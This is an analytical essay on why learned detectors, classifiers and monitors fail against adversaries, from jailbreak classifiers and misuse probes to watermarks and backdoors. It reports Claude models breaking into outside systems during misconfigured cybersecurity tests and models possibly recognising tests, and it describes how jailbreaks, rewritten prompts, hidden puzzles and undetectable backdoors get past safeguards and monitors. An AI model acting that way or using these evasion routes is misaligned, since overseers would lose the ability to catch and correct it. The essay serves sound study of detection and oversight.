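*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate classifiers with one that evaluates the question and answer together, since an answer can look harmless on its own. This took more compute, so the final system first screens every exchange with a linear probe on the model's activations and sends only the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. The probe works like the deception probes but detects harmful content. Its threshold can be low because a flag only triggers a second check.

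The table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
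| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of computing. Anthropic says it uses roughly 1% as much as the model it protects. In the same summary, Anthropic claims an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when compared with the older design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it.

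The gain in security is less certain. Testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system, and by January 2026 none had found a universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, that same rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. Testers can also miss a universal jailbreak that exists. Those in the paid programme found none in the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

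Getting past the classifiers can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under two jailbreaks of the kind that had worked against the older design. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other, on a test where guessing gives 25%. Attackers therefore face the same trade-off as spammers, because disguising the content makes it less useful. But the difference between the two results suggests that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

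### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. They tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made up mostly of harmless computer code. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they asked to classify the same prompts.

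| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Automated jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Probe that takes the highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

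Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the many harmless tokens dilute the scores of the harmful ones. If 100 tokens score 10 and 900,000 score 0, the average is about 0.001. Taking the highest score avoids this, but in a long prompt, any of hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens may score high by accident. The third probe averages over short windows and takes the highest result, which reduces the effect of a single high-scoring token without hiding a short harmful passage.

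This fixed the length problem but did not stop adversaries. Another model produced the automated jailbreaks in the last column by rewriting each request once, without feedback from the probe, and the third probe still missed 42.5% of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against adaptive attacks. These results don't fit well with Anthropic's view that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since requests for help with a cyberattack look very much like ordinary security work.

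As with spam, the threshold depends on how rare attacks are. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. When the probe decided the clear cases and left about 8% to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put misuse probes based on this work into production.

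### Conditions that the main cases lack

Spammers and jailbreakers have to send their attempts through the provider's system, so the provider can count those attempts, close accounts and train on what it sees. But someone who forges a training log, redraws a watermarked picture or runs an essay through a humanizer can work in private and submit only the finished result.

Fresh labels are also scarcer in most of the main cases. A membership auditor rarely learns whether a document was in the training data, and researchers still disagree about which of a model's statements are lies. Fresh labels are easier to get for AI-text detectors, because developers can generate text with each new model or humanizer and retrain on it. But schools seldom learn for certain who wrote a disputed essay, so developers get few reliable labels from actual use. Retraining can't strengthen watermarks already in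 circulation.

The attackers in the main cases also need fewer successes. A spammer needs thousands of deliveries, while a student may need to pass off only one essay and a thief needs one accepted log. False alarms are also harder to correct. A recipient can retrieve a message from the spam folder, but a student may have trouble disproving an accusation of cheating. The weapons classifiers share part of this problem, because a single universal jailbreak could do serious harm before anyone noticed it. They can tolerate isolated misses only if one or a few answers are too little to help an attacker.

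Several of the main cases have evidence that doesn't depend on a learned model, such as signed metadata for pictures, planted canaries for training data and exact replay for training logs. Deception probes have no obvious equivalent, since the text monitors that could back them up are also learned. They must also withstand further training, which can change the model they read, whereas a user trying to evade a misuse probe can change only the prompt.

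## Explanations of the failures, tested against the cases

If the failures had a single cause, it would be present in the verifiers that attackers defeated and absent from those that held up, such as exact replay and spam filters. Five candidates are plausible enough to test.

### Five candidate causes

One candidate explanation is that the proxy is looser than the property. A verifier can pass a fake only if it would accept some things that lack the property, and this is true in all nine cases. Even a zero-knowledge proof has this gap. According to *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), research on verifiable machine learning has mostly proved that a computation ran correctly, not that the model has the statistical qualities people want. But digital signatures also have a loose proxy, since there are forgeries that would pass, so a loose proxy makes failure possible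 but doesn't explain why some verifiers fail and others don't.

A verifier's own records can't reveal how many fakes it has passed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for verifiers whose verdicts developers use to train models. Suppose a verifier has accepted 1,000 answers, and either all of them are correct or 100 are wrong. The recorded prompts, answers and verdicts are the same in both cases, so a monitor that applies a fixed rule to them must reach the same conclusion. It will therefore either raise a false alarm when all the answers are correct or miss the 100 errors when they exist.

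Another candidate is that testers measure average errors, while an adversary looks for the worst ones. Let m(x) be the chance that the verifier passes x, where x is something it should catch. Then

mean miss rate = sum over all x of D(x) · m(x)

worst-case miss rate = maximum of m(x) over all x in F

where D(x) is the share of the test data that x makes up, and F is the set of inputs that the threat model lets the adversary produce.

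Suppose a detector misses 1% of machine-written essays, and a student has a program write 300 versions of one essay. If each version independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The mean miss rate is still 1%, but if any version passes, the worst-case rate over the 300 is 100%. The student still has to know which version to hand in. A student who can't query the detector or practise on a similar one has to pick at random, and the detector catches 99% of random picks.

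*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance whatever the party making the claim does from those that limit only the average error over a set of tasks. The keyed text watermark has one of each. Its false alarm rate has a calculated limit, but its miss rate is only an average over the edits that somebody tried.

A verifier may also fail because nothing makes fakes hard to find. Digital signatures rely on a hardness assumption for this. Proof-of-learning had only a conjecture about how hard forgery is, and the straight-line forgery got around it. A random draw that the adversary can't predict can also make fakes hard to find. A hardness assumption has to apply to the attack that the adversary uses. The cryptographic text watermarks rely on one that stops people from discovering the pattern, but it doesn't make the text hard to rewrite.

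A fourth possible explanation is that the two distributions a verifier has to separate are converging, which is the idea behind the total-variation bound on AI-text detectors. If this were the cause, verifiers would perform badly on ordinary inputs even without an attack. Membership tests do perform badly on them, but SynthID and the best text detectors don't. An attacker can push the distributions together, for instance by adding noise to a watermarked picture, but that describes how the attack works without explaining why the verifier is vulnerable to it.

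Finally, the adversary may win because it moves last and gets feedback. Moving last seems to matter more, since the straight-line forgery, MarkNull and Hide&Seek all worked without querying the verifier.

### Nine cases against five causes

The table shows whether each condition holds in each case. The column on distributions refers to ordinary inputs, before any attack.

| Case | Loose proxy | Good average, bad worst case | Fakes cheap to find | Distributions close | Adversary moves last |
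|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-image detectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proof-of-learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, because the checks are predictable |
| Exact replay and proofs | Yes, if the statement is the wrong one | No | No | No | No, the verifier draws after the trainer commits |
| Image watermarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keyed text watermarks | Yes | For misses only | Yes, by rewriting | Only for short texts | Yes |
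| AI-text detectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for most chatbot text | Yes |
| Membership inference | Yes | No, the average is poor too | Makes little difference | Yes | No adversary needed |
| Deception probes | Yes | Partly, some averages are poor too | Probably | Unclear | Possibly, through training |
| Spam and misuse filters | Yes | Yes | Partly, disguise weakens the message | Only for some requests | No, the provider keeps updating |

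The ease of making fakes and the adversary's last move come closest to separating the failures from the successes, and each matters most when the other is present. A digital signature survives an adversary who moves last because finding a forgery is infeasible. A spam filter survives easy disguises because the provider gets another move and a few missed messages do little harm. Image detectors, proof-of-learning, both kinds of watermark and AI-text detectors have neither protection.

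Learning is not on the list of explanations because verifiers can fail without it. The best example is the keyed text watermark, which a paraphrase removes even though the detector contains no trained model. The distance check in proof-of-learning also failed, and it isn't learned either. Spam filters are learned and still useful. Learning does make matters worse in two ways. A trained network supplies gradients that guide the attacker's search, and nobody can describe the set of inputs it accepts well enough to prove anything about that set. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that several earlier proof systems for learned models rely on hand-designed verifiers.

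Membership inference needs a different explanation. On large language models, the tests do only somewhat better than guessing, even when nobody is trying to defeat them. The information is mostly missing from what the auditor can measure, so neither a hardness assumption nor giving the auditor the last move would help.

Deception probes fail partly for a reason that none of the five candidate explanations covers. Testers need to know which statements are lies to compute either miss rate, and researchers often don't know. Until the labels improve, it will be hard to tell how many of the failures have another cause.

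### Every task has a watermark, a defence or an attack

We can't tell from particular failures whether a better verifier is possible. Several theorems address that question by treating attacker and defender as players with limited computing power. The broadest, proved in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), is that every learnable classification task has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence and a transferable attack.

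A watermark here is a secret set of test questions, not a mark in text or pictures, that an owner can use to show that someone copied a classifier. The questions look ordinary, but anyone who has the classifier and lacks the computing power to train another gets too many of them wrong. An adversarial defence is a classifier with an alarm. Whatever inputs an attacker sends, the defender either labels most of them correctly or raises the alarm, and seldom raises it for ordinary inputs. A transferable attack is a set of inputs that look ordinary but cause errors in every model that defenders with a given amount of computing power can build.

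If learning the task takes S operations, the defence also takes about S operations and holds against attackers limited to somewhat fewer than √S. If S is a trillion, those attackers have well under a million operations. Głuch and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a defender should plan to use about the square of the number of operations available to the attacker, which is enough whenever a defence exists under their assumptions.

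The proof sets up a game between everyone who might plant such a watermark and everyone who might remove it. Each side chooses from finitely many programs of a given size, so the game has an equilibrium. If the removers do well enough at the equilibrium, the defender can turn their strategy into a classifier with an alarm. If they don't, the planters' questions provide either a watermark or a transferable attack.

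One of the theorem's possible outcomes is a detector that works, so the theorem doesn't prove that detectors fail. It also doesn't determine which outcome applies to photographs or essays. For tasks of limited VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination), Głuch and colleagues proved that a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. They also used encryption to construct a task with a transferable attack, and showed that any task with such an attack yields two kinds of data that differ greatly but that no one with limited computing power can tell apart. A large total variation distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a practical detector exists.

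*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, revised in October 2026 by Gluch and colleagues, removes the watermark from the list by showing that every learnable classification task has either a defence or a transferable attack when the stronger side has about the square of the other's computing power. The proof relies on one of two labels being wrong whenever they differ. This doesn't hold for generative tasks, where two different answers can both be good, and the paper constructs a generative task that has neither a defence nor a transferable attack when the gap in computing power is smaller.

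### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on customers the company hasn't seen and finds it accurate. A dishonest company could still keep a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the classifier approves the loan. Random tests would almost never include an altered application, so the bank would find a low average error even if the worst-case error were as high as possible.

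The result has two versions. In the black-box version, the bank can query the model but can't inspect it. The company can put a backdoor in any classifier, and without the key the bank can't feasibly find a single input on which the honest and backdoored classifiers differ. This assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. In the white-box version, the bank has all the weights and the training data and still can't tell an honest model from a backdoored one. That proof covers two simple learning methods, not large language models, and assumes that certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random graphs are hard. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements one of the white-box constructions in code.

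In these theorems, computational hardness keeps the attacker's backdoor from being detected. Even if a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, an undetectable backdoor for that method would yield a classifier that looks the same but has an adversarial example for every input. No efficient test of the finished model could then certify it as robust.

Checking the training might still work. In the white-box version, the company follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A verifier could prevent this by supplying those numbers and requiring a proof of correct training. But the client would have to know which algorithm to specify, and clients often hire a company because they lack that knowledge.

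Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of examples can't hide a backdoor with cryptographic security. Any training procedure that installs the backdoor from those labels also learns the rule that triggers it, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. Kaneko assumes that the defender has such examples. Getting them is a separate problem, because access to a model's weights doesn't reveal which inputs trigger the backdoor.

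### Filters weaker than the model they screen

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that read a prompt before a language model does and use much less computing power than the model. They proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, however many processors the solver has. A harmful request can be hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

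If the model and the user share a secret key, much stronger filters also fail, under the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist. A similar theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, including filters that run longer than the model. However, its proof also constructs the definition of "harmful".

Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof is contrived, since it has to look for hidden puzzles and solve them, but they still conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model. The theorem supports only the narrower conclusion that no weak filter works for every possible model. It doesn't show that filters must fail on a model whose developer wants them to work, and it doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internals. The misuse probes at Anthropic and Google read the model's activations, so they may avoid this limit.

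Letting the filter rewrite prompts doesn't solve the problem. Ball and colleagues proved that if a common type of text watermark survives a certain class of edits, a harmful request can survive a filter that makes only those edits. More robust watermarks would therefore make this kind of filter weaker. A filter that rewrote prompts more thoroughly might still remove the request, much as moving randomly from one good answer to another can remove a watermark.

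### Correcting answers without detecting attacks

A defender doesn't always have to find an attack to stop it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at some limit as a clock does. It gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and computes

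P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

The u cancels out, so the result is right whenever all three calculations are. Each is a random question, so this happens with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, even if x + y is one of the questions the program gets wrong. Repeating this with 101 values of u and taking the most common result gives the right answer about 99% of the time, without anyone needing to know which questions the program gets wrong.

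They proved similar results for models when the correct answers are close to a linear formula, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. This assumption is about the task, so the model can be malicious. The approach addresses the gap between average and worst case, because a model that is accurate on average then gives good answers on the inputs an attacker would choose. But the task must split into random questions whose answers combine into the one wanted, and it is hard to see how to split the question of whether a machine wrote an essay in this way.

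Tramèr proved that, if computing time is ignored, detecting attacks that make small changes to images is nearly as hard as classifying the images correctly. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) shows that for generative tasks, when computing power is limited, a defender can sometimes answer an attacker's question correctly without being able to detect the attack. In the paper's current version, each correct answer advances a long calculation by some steps, and encryption hides how far the calculation has already gone. A fixed model eventually gets a question beyond what its training prepared it for. The defender can't recognise that question as unusual, but can answer it by doing the extra steps after receiving it.

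The task is artificial, and the evidence from practical systems is less encouraging. A 2022 study by Croce and colleagues, cited by Gluch and colleagues, tested image defences that adapt after seeing the input. None did better than fixed defences, and all took more computing time.

### Published breaks and quiet successes

Verifiers may fail less often than published results suggest, because researchers publish successful attacks but seldom write papers about failed attacks or verifiers that work. For example, suppose attackers can break 50 of 100 verifiers. If researchers publish all 50 breaks but only 5 of the 50 failed attacks, about 91% of the published results are breaks.

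Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. In security venues, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one. An attack paper needs to show only one failure, while a defence has to work in general, and companies have little reason to publish the protections they use. These figures suggest a bias towards attack papers, but they don't measure how many failed attacks went unpublished.

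Other critics question whether the breaks matter. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that early failures have made researchers too distrustful, so reviewers reject defences over unspecified adaptive attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that robustness can cost a business more than it saves. Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system relied on the thirteen defences they broke.

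Selection for publication can also make verifiers look better than they are, because reviewers find a claim of near-perfect robustness more tempting than a claim of a small improvement. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes Sabre, the second defence in two years that a leading security conference accepted despite clear flaws in its evaluation. In each case, one to three bugs produced the apparent robustness. Research on membership inference shows the same bias, since many of its strong published results came from flawed datasets.

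The best check on the sceptic's argument about selection is a sample that researchers chose before attacking it. Tramèr and colleagues' sample contained thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, and all thirteen failed. If the sample were random and half of all such defences could withstand a good attack, the chance of that result would be 1 in 8,192. A random sample with that result would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of such defences would fail. The sample wasn't random, and it covered only defences published by 2020. Selection can't explain away the failures in that field, but it could still account for part of the record on training logs, where a few groups picked which schemes to attack.

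Newer defences may also do better. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) reported a learned detector of adversarial images that beat earlier detectors on three image collections, with each attack designed for the detector it faced. But a version without the "signature" that gives the method its name scored even higher in the paired attacks, so the detector's advantage probably comes from something else. Outside researchers would need to attack the detector before it could count as a success.

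## When oversight can rely on a learned detector

Nobody knows what share of learned detectors would withstand a good attack, so a regulator, an auditor or a laboratory can't decide whether to use one by counting published breaks. It has to consider mainly five things about its own case: how much harm a miss would do, how much harm a false alarm would do and to whom, whether the adversary can test against the detector, whether new labels will be available, and whether an exact check exists.

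How sure an overseer has to be before acting on an alarm depends on how bad false alarms and misses are. If a false alarm does harm A and a miss does harm M, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is right exceeds A / (A + M). Suppose violations are so rare that only about 9% of a detector's alarms are right. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes of a reviewer's time and a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%, so every alarm is worth reviewing. If an alarm leads straight to a punishment, and punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as missing a guilty one, the threshold is about 91%, so these alarms are not reliable enough to act on. Institutions may also flag too readily, because they suffer from the misses while other people suffer from the false alarms.

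Keeping a detector private helps less if everyone can see its effects. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) simulated an adversary who watches which accounts a regulator freezes, infers the detector's threshold, and splits large transactions to stay below it. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lets companies restrict their text-watermark detectors to verified experts. But according to the law firm Freshfields, companies must also make their watermark detectors interoperable by February 2, 2027, and one of the four permitted ways is a public interface that passes each query to the right detector. Such an interface would help newsrooms, but it would also let anyone check whether rewriting a text has removed its watermark.

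An overseer who gets no fresh labels from ordinary use can make some by planting known violations, but this measures the catch rate only for violations that somebody thought to plant. If an exact check can answer part of the question, the learned detector can help decide where to apply it. Some exact checks should still be random, because forgers of proof-of-learning could predict which training steps the verifier would repeat, and they made only those steps genuine.

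### The detection rate that deters a cheater

Suppose a cheater gains G if the detector misses the cheating and pays a penalty F if it doesn't. If d is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay when

dF > (1 − d)G, which is the same as d > G / (F + G)

Suppose a company could save $10 million by breaking a rule, but would lose those savings and pay a penalty if caught. With a $40 million penalty, a detection chance above 20% is enough to deter it. The chance must exceed 50% if the penalty is $10 million, and 80% if it is $2.5 million. A detector that misses most violations can therefore still deter them if the penalty is large and the would-be cheater believes it will be imposed.

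This describes incentives, and it is weak evidence that any particular company has complied. If the chance of detection is just above 20%, a company that cheats anyway goes undetected almost 80% of the time. An overseer who can't tolerate even one violation needs a much higher chance of detection.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a company that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply. If honest companies also pay the penalty with probability a, the condition becomes d > (G + aF) / (F + G). In the example, a 10% false-alarm rate raises the required detection probability from 20% to 28%.

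This reasoning fits what cryptographers call a covert adversary. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, define this as a party that is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They had in mind businesses and governments for which exposure would be too embarrassing. Their protocols let two parties compute something together without revealing their inputs, and guarantee that any attempt to cheat is caught with a probability of at least ε. In the basic version, one party sends two encrypted copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, which gives an ε of 1/2. Using ten copies raises ε to 9/10. Cheating can still succeed, but honest parties are never accused.

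The number ε holds for every way of cheating, but a learned detector's catch rate is usually an average over the ways its testers tried. A covert adversary will pick the way that is hardest to detect. If a detector catches 60% of one kind of violation and 5% of another, the d in the formula is 5% for an adversary who knows this and can choose between them. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) accounts for this in its measure of deterrence by dividing the temptation of each possible deviation by its detectability and judging the system by the worst result.

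Cankaya applies the idea of a covert adversary to rival nations that have agreed to restrain AI development. A country could hide messages in small variations in a model's output and blame the variations on rounding errors. Statistical checks limit how much it can hide, but only recomputing every bit would rule out that explanation.

The detection rate needed to deter a country from cheating can also rise over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarted would reach the frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months by month 24. Deterring a secret restart therefore requires more monitoring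 as the pause goes on, and in Gan's example the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. The inputs are illustrative, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates.

Deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender who gets only an uncertain signal of who attacked, and in that model one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Watermarks have a similar weakness, because a mark that names only the company whose AI made a picture doesn't identify the person who posted it.

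### When repeated checks add up

A detector that catches 30% of violations looks much better if a cheater has to pass it ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of passing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

However, misses are often correlated. Suppose half of all cheaters use a method that the detector catches 60% of the time and the other half use one that it never catches. The average catch rate is still 30%, but after ten attempts about 50% of the cheaters remain uncaught. A cheater who can test attempts on the detector, or a good copy of it, submits only what has already passed, so ten checks may catch no more cheaters than one. False alarms on honest people also add up.

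*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from data protection audits. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. One audit then has a 32% chance of finding a given deficient control, and three annual audits have a 68.6% chance. These figures assume that the auditor's chance of recognising a deficiency is independent each time. If the auditor's method instead always misses the same fifth of deficiencies and recognises the rest, three audits have a 62.7% chance, and no number of audits can raise it above 80%, because inspecting different controls each year doesn't help with a deficiency that the auditor can't recognise.

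### Roles for a detector

How good a detector has to be depends on what happens after it raises an alarm, or doesn't.

| Role | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence the detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage for human review | Nobody looks at the case | A reviewer's time | Catch rate on known cases, and random samples of what it passed |
| One layer among several | Small, if another layer catches it | Depends on what a single alarm triggers | Tests of all the layers against the same attack |
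| Deterrent | One successful violation | A penalty for someone honest, and weaker deterrence | Catch rate for the least detectable way of cheating |
| Sole evidence for a sanction | A violation goes unpunished | Punishment of an innocent person | A very low false-alarm rate for people like the accused |
| Sole evidence for a safety claim | Possibly a catastrophe | Delay and extra work | A very low miss rate, even for a model that behaves differently under test |

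Triage is the easiest role to justify for a learned detector. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

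No team of people could have read that much, so the realistic alternative to a learned detector was a far smaller search. But four known cases are too few to test the detector well. Finding all four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 47%, and Anthropic knew about them before it ran the scan. A detector also can't flag transcripts it isn't given, and Anthropic's earlier search for transcripts with internet access had overlooked a set that included the one with the fourth incident.

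The EU's code of practice requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio and video, on the grounds that in most cases no single marking technique is good enough. The two layers often fail for different reasons. A screenshot, for example, loses the metadata but usually keeps the watermark. But a determined adversary can redraw a picture with a generative model, which often removes both. Their failures are then less independent, so multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how often both layers fail.

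Layered checks help only if the adversary has to get past all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers checks that each guard against a different way of breaking an agreement. A country that wants to cheat will choose the way with the weakest check, so the chance of detecting it is roughly that check's detection rate.

Gmail's spam filter works partly as a deterrent, because many spammers can't make money when it blocks nearly all their messages. Its block rate is better evidence than a laboratory result because it comes from real traffic, where spammers choose how to disguise their messages.

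A detector's hardest role is to be the only evidence. The EU's code accepts a watermark alone for text that people can copy and paste, because such text can't carry metadata. A school that checks a pasted essay for Claude's mark therefore has no second mark to consult. Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", since somebody may have changed the text after Claude processed it, and warns that a missing mark doesn't show that a text is free of AI. Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to check the signed metadata on a file, but access to the watermark detector remains restricted.

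An institution that punishes someone based on a detector's result needs a limit on false alarms. A keyed watermark or a planted canary can provide that limit, but only for the narrow question it is designed to test. A developer who declares a model safe needs a limit on misses instead, and no learned detector yet provides one for every way a model might misbehave.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

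Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. The argument relied on several claims rather than a single detector: that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that Anthropic's alignment assessment makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely, and that safeguards, including automated monitoring, would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

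In October the evaluation group METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

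The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. The distinction that Jurkovic and colleagues drew matters for the next risk report because a later model may be much more capable. If so, the same conclusion will have to rest on the monitoring and the alignment assessment, both of which they doubted.

### Why developers can't do without learned monitors

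Exact checks can't detect intent. Repeating a model's computation bit for bit would confirm that the model produced a certain answer but wouldn't show whether it meant to deceive anyone, and a proof of training has the same limit. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and describes monitors as a core approach to stopping an agent before it does harm. Typically, one frontier model reviews the actions and written reasoning of another. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that such monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally.

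This is a good argument for running learned monitors, but it doesn't make the absence of an alert better evidence that nothing is wrong. AISI also reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so a catch rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor.

monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about the monitors: that they cover every internal use, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that they are themselves trustworthy. Trust is probably the hardest of these to test. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and a monitor that shares a flaw with the agent it watches may miss the behaviour that the flaw produces, however many times it looks.
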